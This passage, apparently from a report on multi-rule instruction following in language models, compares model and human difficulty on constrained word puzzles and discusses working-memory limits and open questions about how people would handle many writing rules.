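None of these studies gave its rule sets to people, and there seem to be no published human pass rates for comparable sets. The nearest comparison is *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which used word puzzles with restrictions on letters, though finding one word is a much smaller task than writing an essay under eight rules. Between four-letter words and words of seven or more letters, the share that people found fell by a factor of only 1.3, to 69%. The share that models found fell by a factor of between 1.5 and 71, and small models found just 0.3% of the long words.

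Vasileva notes that five or six rules is close to estimates of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at about seven and Nelson Cowan at about four. She does not claim that the cause is the same. The resemblance is also weak evidence of how well people would follow that many rules, because a writer can keep the list on the desk and correct the essay against each rule, while people in a memory test have to recall items they can no longer see.

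With enough time, people might keep nearly all the rules, or they might miscount and give up. It is also unknown which rule they would drop when the rules cannot all be kept, and how often they would object. The answers would probably depend on whether people could revise. The models in the main test could revise only while reasoning or by writing a new version within the same reply.
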